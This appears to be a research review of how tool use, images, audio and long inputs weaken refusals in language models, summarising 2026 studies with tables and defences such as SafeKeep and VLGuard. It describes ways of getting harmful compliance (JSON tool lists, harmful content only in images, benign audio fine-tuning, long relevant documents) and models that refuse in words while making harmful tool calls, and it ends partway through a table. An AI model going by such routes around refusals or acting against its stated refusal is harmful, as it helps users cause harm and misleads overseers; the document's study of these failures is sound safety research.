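Tools can make a model less safe without any new training. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models with and without tools, leaving the weights unchanged. Each of the 7,937 test prompts combined an image with a question, such as a photo of a pickpocket and a request to explain how to do the same. With tools, a model could label objects in the image, zoom in, read text or run Python code.

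The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse, averaged over three benchmarks. Replies that gave a suitable warning counted as safe.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% | 12.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.5% | 36.9% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% | 39.8% | 5.2 |
| AdaReasoner-7B | 66.3% | 71.2% | 4.9 |
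| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7% | 43.8% | 3.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.4% | 42.1% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 2.3 |

With tools, failure rates rose by an average of 5.7 points, and they rose for every model on every benchmark. GPT-5.4 answered 508 requests with tools that it had refused without them, and refused 327 that it had answered before. This is a net increase in failures of 2.3 points, although its behavior changed on 10.5% of prompts. Some of those changes are probably noise, but noise alone wouldn't produce more lost refusals than new ones in all 33 combinations of model and benchmark.

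The failure rates of two of the open models, Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.6, rose by 16 and 17 points on the VLSBench benchmark, but the same counts of changed prompts imply rises of only about 4 and 7 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The result also doesn't seem to come from the particular software that connected the models to their tools. Google's version of Gemini 3 Flash with built-in image tools failed to refuse 48.2% of the requests, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version. This comparison is less exact than the others because Takehi and colleagues couldn't control which tools the model used.

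### Does the request get lost among the tool outputs?

Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool outputs dilute the harmful request, which makes up a smaller share of the model's input as results accumulate.

When a model was given tools and shown requests it had refused without them, its failure rate was close to zero if it called no tools and rose steadily with one, two, and three or more calls, resembling a dose-response relationship. The calls could be a result of the decision to comply as well as a cause of it, because the models chose how many to make. A model that decides to refuse has no reason to zoom in on the picture, while one that has decided to help may use several tools. A better test would assign the number of calls at random.

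In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models only a zoom tool, which either worked normally or returned the original image unchanged. The average failure rate was 34.0% with the real tool and 34.2% with the fake one. So zooming doesn't weaken refusals by cropping the harmful part out of view or by revealing distracting details. Making the call, or being set up to make calls, seems to matter more than the image the tool returns.

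The most direct test of dilution was to repeat the request. After a model had used tools and written an answer, the researchers discarded that answer, showed the model the original question and image again, and asked for a new answer, without adding any safety warning or reminder. Failures fell by 7.6% on average. If that is a relative change, it is about 3 points, or roughly half of the increase in failures from tools.

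This fits the dilution account, but the models also got a second chance to answer, and the researchers didn't repeat the question to models without tools. The fake zoom had already shown the models the original image again without making them safer, so if repetition helped, it was probably the repetition of the written question.

Tools also changed how refusals began. Among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, 52.3% of replies with tools opened by describing the image, compared with about 19% of replies without them. The researchers think that reporting what the tools found draws attention away from safety. But these replies all ended in refusals, so they can't show that a descriptive opening causes a model to comply.

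The wording of the prompts explains little of the rise in failures. For the five commercial models, failures rose by 4.2 points with detailed instructions and 3.8 points with very short ones. But even the short prompt told the models to use tools, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of being told to use them.

### Seeing a tool and being told to use it

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues made that separation in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave eight open models the same harmful requests under five conditions. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, so the tools could carry out the harm. The averages below come from the per-model results.

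| Condition | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 92% | 73% to 100% |
| Agent instructions but no tools | 94% | 81% to 99% |
| Tools visible, model told to reply in prose | 77% | 55% to 89% |
| The same, with agent instructions to call tools | 69% | 40% to 85% |
| Tools visible, model told to act | 53% | 10% to 79% |

Listing the tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even though the instructions asked for a written reply. Telling the model to act reduced them further. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in chat but 10% when told to act. Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on refusals.

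In the first two conditions, a classifier judged the written reply, while in the others a program looked for calls to the harmful tools. Because the scoring method changed, the exact size of each step between conditions is uncertain.

The models still recognized harm when they had tools. A direction in the models' activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat also separated them reasonably well in the tool setting. But with tools, a request had to be more harmful before the models refused it. Among the third of requests ranked least harmful by a model's activations, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools interfere with the step from recognizing harm to refusing. Reasoning models seem to fail at the same step.

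These effects are much larger than the 5.7 points in Takehi and colleagues' study. One plausible reason is that a zoom tool can't carry out a harmful action, while AgentHarm gives the model a function that does so when called. The models differ too, since Takehi and colleagues tested several large commercial systems and Rodríguez and colleagues tested only open models.

### The format of the tool list

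If seeing a list of tools is enough to weaken refusals, the cause might be the list's content or its format. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the weaker refusals mainly to the format. Developers usually list each tool's name, purpose and required inputs in JSON, a structured format with brackets and labeled fields.

In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To find the cause of the drop, the researchers computed a refusal direction from chat prompts and measured how well it separated harmful requests from harmless ones as they added parts of the agent's prompt. They measured separation with AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

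| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Adding the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Adding instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Adding the tool list in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Tool list rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Tool list in JSON with made-up words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
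| Chat padded to the agent prompt's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The tool list caused the largest drop in separation in all three models. Padding a chat prompt to the same length had a much smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Rewriting the list as plain text recovered most of the lost separation for Llama and Mistral and about half for Qwen. Keeping the JSON but replacing the meaningful words with invented ones recovered little. The models may have learned during tool training that such a list is a cue to act, but Pan and colleagues didn't test this.

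Part of the drop occurs because the direction changes, not because the signal is lost. When the researchers computed a new direction from Llama's agent prompts, the score rose from 0.740 to 0.834, recovering about half of the apparent loss. This agrees with Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that information about harm survives.

Pan and colleagues also changed Llama's activations directly. They computed the average shift that the JSON format causes on harmful requests and subtracted it while the model was replying as an agent. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Subtracting twice as much made 77.5% of the replies unusable. The format therefore contributes to harmful calls in this model, although reversing its effect restored fewer than half of the refusals.

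The researchers also built a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before the agent acts, the same model reads the request with the tools described in plain text and judges whether it is safe. If it is, the agent proceeds with the usual JSON. Across four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, the average refusal rate on AgentHarm rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. When the safety check used JSON, the rate rose only to 45.0%. The plain text therefore accounted for a little over half of the gain, and the separate safety check for the rest.

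With SafeKeep, reported overall accuracy rose from 60.9% to 79.6%, but correct handling of harmless requests appears to have fallen from about 98% to 89%. The lower figures are implied by the refusal rates and the overall accuracy, which is an average over equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to what it will do with tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matching chat and tool versions of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They then looked only at the requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how often it made an unsafe tool call for the matching version:

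| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but on the requests they had refused, Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often as Llama. Command R's low figure is less reassuring because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool version of each request also named the tools to use, so some of the gap between chat and tool use may come from the difference in wording.

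A system prompt with explicit safety rules helped some models much more than others. Compared with a neutral prompt, it reduced the share of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a weak refusal signal explains the gap. Lower activation along the refusal direction predicted unsafe calls in all five models. But restoring the signal to its level in the matching chat prompt stopped only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It stopped 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no call at all, and the calls that remained were still mostly unsafe. The refusal direction seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

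A model sometimes refuses a harmful request in writing but takes the harmful action in the same reply. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of the tool calls models made for harmful requests came with a genuine written refusal. A test that checks only the text would count each of those replies as safe.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text sometimes makes it refuse harmful tool calls too. The same study trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the data. In three cases, the models then made fewer harmful calls and still used the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests. In other cases, the training made models less able to use the tool when they should. Llama-3.2-3B called it on only 80.7% of harmless requests, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling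 it on harmless requests.

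## What happens to refusals when a model learns to see or hear?

A language model's safety training covers text. To let the model see or hear, developers have to add networks that convert images or audio into a form it can process. Early models built this way often complied with harmful requests that the underlying language model refused. Newer ones refuse harmful text about as often with an image as without one, but many still comply when the harmful content appears only in the image.

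### From pixels to vectors

A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. For images, a separate network called an encoder divides the image into patches and produces a vector for each one. A much smaller network, the projector, then converts these vectors into the size and format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors and the user's question as a single sequence. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that appears in many of these studies, turns every image into 576 vectors.

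Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, describe the usual training in two stages. In the first, developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projector, using images with captions. The training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}=-\log P_\Theta\big(X_a\mid f_W(H_v)\big),$$

where $H_v$ is the encoder's output, $f_W$ is the projector, and $P_\Theta$ is the probability that the language model gives to the correct caption $X_a$. In the second stage, developers use questions and answers about images, and they usually train the language model too. Some early models kept the language model frozen throughout, but training it gives better results on images.

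This design allows three explanations for a loss of refusals, and each needs a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Training changed the language model's weights | The same text requests, without images, before and after training |
| Image vectors lie in a region that safety training never covered | The same harmful text, with and without an irrelevant image |
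| The image carries harm that the text leaves out | The same intent, stated in the text or shown only in the image |

The uncovered region can exist because text inputs are limited to the fixed set of vectors for the model's vocabulary, while image vectors can lie anywhere.

### Text requests after visual training

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on the weights by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to process images, after automatic filters had removed unsafe text and images from the training data. Average harmful compliance on text-only prompts rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Most of this average comes from WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. On SorryBench, which has plainer requests, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%.

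The model also refused 19.6% of harmless prompts that look harmful, down from 68%, so it had become less likely to refuse in general. Its scores on ordinary language tasks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the damage.

An earlier study, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues' *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), found smaller losses. It gave three image models and their original language models the same harmful text and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance:

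| Language model and its image version | Direct harmful instructions (AdvBench) | Harmful questions (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B to LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3.3% to 6.5% | 9.5% to 26.5% |
| Vicuna 13B to LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.4% to 2.1% | 5.5% to 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat to MiniGPT-v2 | 0% to 19.0% | 3.0% to 16.5% |

Harmful training data explained part of the loss. An automatic classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data, including sexual material and jailbreak prompts. Retraining the 7B model without them lowered its rate on XSTest from 26.5% to 22.5%, still more than twice Vicuna's.

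Visual training damages text refusals to varying degrees. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites two other studies in which it barely affected refusals. Changes to the weights also can't explain why a finished model would refuse a request in text but fulfill it when an image is involved.

### The same request in text and with an image

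Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, gave six models 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a safety test with a text version and an image version of each request. Every model refused the image versions less often:

| Model | Refusals, text only | Refusals, text and image | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | −40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.4% | 4.0% | −26.3 |
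| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | −32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2% | 49.3% | −27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | −26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | −22.1 |

The average refusal rate of the four open models, at the top of the table, fell by 31.6 percentage points, from about 58% to 26%.

Zhang and colleagues ran two checks to see whether the models had failed to refuse because they didn't understand the image versions. Two commercial models judged that at least 97% of the harmful pairs expressed the same intent. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the open models' replies that weren't refusals. On average, 61% addressed the harmful request, 31% addressed it partly and 7% were off topic, so in about 92% of cases the model had understood at least part of what the user wanted.

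The second check is weaker evidence than it appears, because it probably covered a small sample. LLaVA-NeXT fully addressed the request in only 25% of its replies and partly addressed it in 68.75%. Those percentages are exact sixteenths, which would be impossible if the check had covered all 933 of its unrefused replies.

The image versions also differ from the text versions in two ways. They add a picture and remove the harmful word from the text. A question about making a bomb, for example, might become a question about making "this product", with a picture of a bomb. The comparison therefore can't show whether refusals fell because of the image vectors or because the text no longer mentioned the harm.

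### Blank images

Adding a blank image to an unchanged request distinguishes between the two explanations, because the harmful words stay in the text and the image contains nothing. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 7B complied with 15% of 100 harmful instructions given as text alone and 34% when a blank image was added. Yang and colleagues likewise say that blank or irrelevant images are enough to make image models answer prompts they would otherwise refuse.

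In newer models, adding an image mostly no longer weakens refusals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 472 harmful requests. The average refusal rate was 92.6% without an image and 92.5% with a blank one. The change in individual models ranged from a 10-point rise in Qwen3-VL-2B to a 7.4-point fall in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Photos of ordinary scenes raised refusals slightly on average.

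Li and colleagues tested only requests that models consistently refused in text and left out borderline requests, where a small disturbance would be most likely to change the outcome. Even so, a result from LLaVA-1.5 is a poor guide to how a blank image affects a model from 2026.

### The modality gap

One possible explanation for the blank-image effect in older models is the modality gap, the separation between image vectors and text vectors inside the model. After the first training stage, LLaVA's image vectors were more than 30 times as far from its text vectors as the text vectors were from each other. If safety training shaped the model's behavior only in the region occupied by text vectors, refusals might fail outside it.

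Yang and colleagues tested whether models with a larger gap are less safe. They measured the gap with the modality integration rate,

$$\text{MIR}=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{FID}\big(f_k^{v},f_k^{t}\big),$$

where $f_k^v$ and $f_k^t$ are the rescaled image and text vectors at layer $k$, and FID measures how much the two sets differ in their average and spread. The gap correlated with the rate of unsafe replies at 0.71 in the finished models, and at 0.78 when the researchers measured the gap after the first stage. But they compared only a handful of models, which also differ in their training data and design.

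Their experiment is better evidence. During the first stage, they added a penalty for the distance between image and text vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}+\frac{\alpha}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\big\|f_a^v-f_b^t\big\|^2.$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of image and text vectors, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. The method used no safety data. The average rate of unsafe replies fell from 50.4% to 44.8% in LLaVA-1.5, from 39.5% to 30.6% in ShareGPT4V, and from 54.4% to 30.1% in MiniGPT-4. The MiniGPT-4 averages cover only some of the tests.

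The gap contributes to the problem, but it explains only a small part of it in LLaVA. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, gave unsafe replies to 12.4% of the text-only prompts, so the penalty removed about 15% of the difference between the two models. The penalty barely changed the result on FigStep, a test that puts harmful instructions into an image as written text (59.0% before, 58.8% after).

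### The activation shift

Zou and colleagues propose that images move a model's activations in one particular direction, which makes a request look safer than it is. They replaced each image with a written caption and compared the two versions of the request. With $\mu$ for average activations, they computed

$$s=\mu_{\text{harmless text}}-\mu_{\text{harmful text}},\qquad m=\mu_{\text{with image}}-\mu_{\text{with caption}}.$$

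The vector $s$ points from harmful to harmless, the opposite of the refusal direction. The vector $m$ is the shift from using an image instead of a caption. The cosine of the angle between them measures how closely that shift points toward the harmless side. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The cosine was above 0.7 for harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-4 fulfilled and below 0.2 for those they did not fulfill. Blank images also pushed requests toward the harmless side. A probe trained on text requests then labeled about 70% of the harmful image requests as safe.

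The modality-gap account is about how far image vectors are from text vectors, while the activation-shift account is about which direction they lie in. A large shift at right angles to $s$ wouldn't make a request look safer. Both accounts can be true if part of the gap lies along $s$.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea that refusal depends on the direction in which a model's activations move, not just the distance. They took harmless requests with images and moved the activations by the same distance in three directions. The models refused 68% to 92% of the requests when the activations moved toward refusal, 0% to 8% when they moved the opposite way, and 0% to 18% when they moved at right angles.

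They also estimated how far along the refusal direction an input must lie before the model refuses. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests passed this threshold but only 43% of the image versions did. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the shares were 89% and 52%. Both image figures are close to the models' actual refusal rates of about 50%.

Refusal therefore still works when an image is present, but many harmful requests no longer trigger it. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also finds that refusal directions computed from text carry over to images and video. But Zhang and colleagues had to estimate a separate threshold for images, so the mechanism doesn't carry over unchanged.

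### Is the image itself to blame?

To correct the shift, Zou and colleagues removed the part of it that lies along $s$:

$$\hat{x}=x_{\text{image}}-\frac{(x_{\text{image}}-x_{\text{caption}})\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s.$$

On requests that included an image of harmful text, this correction lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful compliance from 69.3% to 39.7%. But taking the dot product of both sides of its equation with $s$ gives $\hat{x}\cdot s=x_{\text{caption}}\cdot s$, so the corrected activation has the same position along $s$ as the captioned version. If the image shows a bomb, the caption mentions the bomb. The correction could therefore work by compensating for harm that was visible only in the image, even if images themselves had no effect on refusals.

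The same study's benchmark results also suggest this. Across five models, average harmful compliance was 46.6% for text, 44.8% with generated pictures and 69.0% with images of harmful text. If adding any image made requests look much safer, the generated pictures should have raised compliance too. These averages cover 13 kinds of request, and results varied widely among them. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, generated pictures raised compliance on illegal activity from 10.2% to 25.1% but lowered it on malware from 59.6% to 18.8%.

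### Harm that only the image shows

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies requests whose text is harmless on its own. In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text stated the harm, compared with 53.3% when only the image showed it.

The researchers read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures. The model ignored the dangerous part of the image in 37% of them, and responded to the dangerous content without raising any concern in the other 63%. For instance, when asked how to swap the components of "this mechanical item", it identified a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts. Some of these cases are debatable, since replacing a gun part can be legal, but the pattern resembles that of the reasoning models and agents that recognize a risk and help anyway.

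Xiao and colleagues also paired the same unsafe image with two versions of the text, one openly harmful and one innocently worded. The activations were much further toward refusal with the harmful wording. Both versions included the image, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. The model's refusals seem to depend on harmful words in the text.

Attention measurements fit this. At the layers that control refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while harmful parts of an image received only 3.0% of the attention to the image. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because attention to an image is spread across hundreds of vectors.

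### Models trained on several modalities from the start

Most of this evidence comes from models whose developers attached an encoder to a finished language model. Natively multimodal models learn from text and images together from an early stage, which might give them safety behavior that covers both. Li and colleagues included four models released as natively multimodal. The table gives refusal rates from a test in which the text neutrally asked for the steps of the activity in the image, so only the image was harmful.

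| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, blank image | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, image of harmful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with an added encoder (average) | 92.4% | 93.1% | 68.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 98.3% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

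Native training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Two of the four models refused about nine in ten requests with harmful pictures, but the other two, both reasoning models, did worse than the average model with an added encoder. Qwen3.5-9B and its thinking variant refused harmful text almost equally often, but the thinking variant's refusal rate for requests with harmful pictures was 43 points lower. A text-only test would have missed nearly all of that difference. One pair of models isn't enough to show that reasoning caused it.

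All ten models refused more often when the image contained harmful words than when it contained a harmful picture. The models can read the words, which seem to trigger the refusals they learned from text. In the older models that Zou and colleagues tested, images of harmful words got around refusals more effectively than harmful pictures did.

Li and colleagues found further evidence of this dependence on text in the models' neurons. They used text requests to find between 48 and 130 neurons per model whose activity promotes refusal. Switching those neurons off lowered refusals of harmful text by 43 points on average, and refusals of neutral text with a harmful picture by 20 points. The same search with images found at most nine neurons per model, and switching them off had no consistent effect on new images. In some models, however, switching off the text neurons mainly removed standard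 refusal phrases and left the decision to refuse in place.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the effect of images also differs between commercial systems. Takehi and colleagues found that image tools can reduce refusals further.

### An early, cheap repair

Zong and colleagues also built VLGuard, one of the first safety training sets for image models. It has 2,000 images and about 3,000 harmful and harmless instructions with suitable answers. Developers can mix it into the visual training or use it afterwards with a small amount of ordinary data. The researchers report that both methods greatly reduced harmful compliance, cut the success rate of several attacks to nearly zero in many cases, and had little or no effect on helpfulness.

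Lee and colleagues used the same data and found larger drawbacks. Mixing VLGuard into the visual training cut harmful compliance on image tests from 96.2% to 3.1%, but on text-only tests the rate fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%. Training on VLGuard afterwards brought both rates below 1%, but the resulting model refused 73.2% of harmless prompts that look harmful, slightly more than the original Llama-2 had. They describe this second round as training on VLGuard alone, whereas Zong and colleagues recommend adding ordinary data to avoid over-refusal. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

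Safety training in text also carried over poorly to images. When Lee and colleagues trained another image model on text-only safety preferences, its harmful compliance fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on images. Even if text and image refusals share neurons, training that strengthens refusals on text can leave refusals on images nearly unchanged.

### Learning from speech

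*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cascaded systems, which give the language model only a transcript of the speech, possibly with errors, from systems that give it representations of the sound itself. In the second kind, the problems that images cause could also arise with sound. The researchers tested two models, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal, and found that each refused spoken and written prompts at different rates.

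Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three models that could already process speech, so their study measures the effect of further audio training rather than of adding speech. The main training data consisted of spoken factual questions. They trained on random samples and also on the recordings whose vectors lay closest to those of harmful requests. These recordings sounded innocent to a person. One was a question about when the polio vaccine was developed, and the harmful request closest to it was for hacking instructions.

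The table gives harmful compliance on 520 spoken requests from AdvBench.

| Model | Before training | Random quarter of the data | Closest quarter, by the model's own encoder | Highest rate with any selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 58.1% | 87.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 14.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 30.1% | 37.7% |

The models kept most of their general ability, with accuracy on a spoken reasoning test changing by between −5.3 and +0.7 points. The highest compliance rates depend heavily on details of the data. With café noise added to the recordings that produced Kimi-Audio's 87.1% compliance rate, the trained model complied with only 1.0% of the requests.

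The audio encoders stayed frozen, so each spoken request produced the same encoder output before and after training. Any new compliance must come from changes to the language model. The unfamiliarity of the audio vectors can't explain the rise in compliance by itself, because the models refused requests with the same vectors before training. Roh and colleagues suggest that this unfamiliarity still made those refusals fragile, since the models had learned to refuse mostly from text.

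In Audio Flamingo 3, activation along the refusal direction at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 after training on a quarter of the audio data, and to 8 after training on three quarters. Training on written transcripts of the same recordings largely preserved this activation. With a quarter of the data, harmful compliance was 20.2% after audio training and 2.1% after text training. But audio isn't always more damaging than text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful compliance was 9.4% after audio training and 16.4% after text training.

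Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognize harm but have stopped refusing. The frozen encoder doesn't prove this, because it guarantees only that information about the request reaches the language model, which has to recognize the harm and whose weights did change. A system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests provides better evidence. It cut compliance on AdvBench from 65.6% to 0% in one Kimi-Audio model, and from 24.4% to 0% and 30.1% to 0.6% in the other two models. The models could hardly have followed that instruction without some ability to recognize harm, unless the prompt made them refuse harmless requests as well. The researchers report its effect only on harmful requests, so that remains possible.

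## Do longer inputs weaken refusals?

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. It has to hold the whole conversation so far, along with any documents and tool outputs. The original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, while some current models accept more than a million tokens.

In most tests, models become less safe as their input grows. A few become safer, and others refuse more only because they lose track of the task. The content of the extra text often matters more than its length.

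### Extending the window and filling it

Inputs can get longer because developers train a model to handle a larger context window, which changes its weights, or because users put more text into the window it already has. Almost all the evidence concerns the second case.

Extending a context window takes training because a model relies on the position of each token and performs poorly at positions beyond those it saw in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the simplest remedy, which is to scale the new positions down to fit the old range. If a model learned on inputs of up to $L$ tokens and the new limit is $L'$, it treats a token at position $p$ as if it were at position $p\,L/L'$. In an extension from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, position 64,000 becomes position 4,000. The guide recommends further pretraining on 1 to 5 billion tokens of long documents so that the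 model learns to use distant text.

Training a model to handle longer inputs could weaken its refusals, as any other training on harmless data could, but no published study seems to have tested refusals just before and just after it. One reason may be that this training happens early, when a model has few refusals to lose. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, places context extension in the stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. Another reason is that developers focus on capability. *From 128K to 4M* (2025), which presents a method for reaching context windows of 4 million tokens, states that it does not address safety.

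In *LongSafety* (2024), Huang, Liu and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after test. They trained two instruction-tuned models on equal parts of ordinary long instructions and safety examples. They then asked each model multiple-choice questions about inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and measured how often it chose the safe response.

| Safety examples in the training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
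|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| Short examples from HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| Short examples from BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| New examples, long documents removed | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| New examples with their long documents | 54.5% | 63.7% |

The researchers didn't train a model on the long instructions alone, so the results can't show how such training affects safety. Also, both models could already handle inputs of this length.

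Short safety examples seem to carry over fairly well to long inputs if they cover the same kinds of question. In the table, Llama gained 7.2 points from the new examples without their documents, compared with 11.3 with them, and Qwen gained 7.6, compared with 12.2. These results support a weaker claim than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that safety training on short inputs doesn't generalize to long ones.

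At least one large developer has tested long inputs separately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes safety measures for long inputs and two tests of those measures. One test fills the prompt with examples of unsafe behavior to see whether the model copies that behavior.

### Documents on a harmful subject

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a different study with the same name, paired 1,543 risky instructions with web documents on the same subject. The documents averaged about 5,400 words. One instruction asks for a summary of ways to obtain personal information for illegal use. All 16 models gave safe replies less often with the document than without it.

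The size of these drops is misleading. The researchers ran each case with a document twice, once with the instruction before the document and once after it, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. Cases without a document needed only one safe reply. If documents had no effect and the two replies were independent, a model that was safe 74.2% of the time would give two safe replies $0.742^2$, or 55%, of the time. The middle column below makes this adjustment.

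| Model | Safe without a document | Expected from the stricter rule alone | Safe with a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 81% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54% | 40.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 59% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 55% | 13.4% |

The stricter rule could explain all of Mixtral's drop and most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, but well under half of Qwen's and Llama's. It probably explains less than that, because a model that replies safely in one position will often do so in the other. Removing the document may also have made some tasks impossible, such as rewriting it.

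Two smaller experiments avoid part of this problem by varying the document. For 400 of the instructions, Lu and colleagues compared a relevant document with an irrelevant one and with random words, all of the same length. The four models they tested were least safe with the relevant document and about equally safe with the other two.

They also took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and cut the documents to different lengths, always keeping the passages most relevant to the harmful subject. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the documents got longer. The first 500 words made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini much less safe, but adding more text made little further difference.

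For the GPT-4o models, a page of relevant text caused nearly all of the decline. The Llama models kept getting worse as passages were added, even though each passage was less relevant than the last, which suggests that length itself matters for them. But the total amount of relevant text also grew, so the experiment doesn't fully separate its effect from that of length.

### Padding an agent's task

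In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to tasks from AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. They used the easiest versions of the tasks, which include step-by-step instructions, and also ran harmless versions. The table shows what happened as they added more random tokens after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
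|---|---|---|
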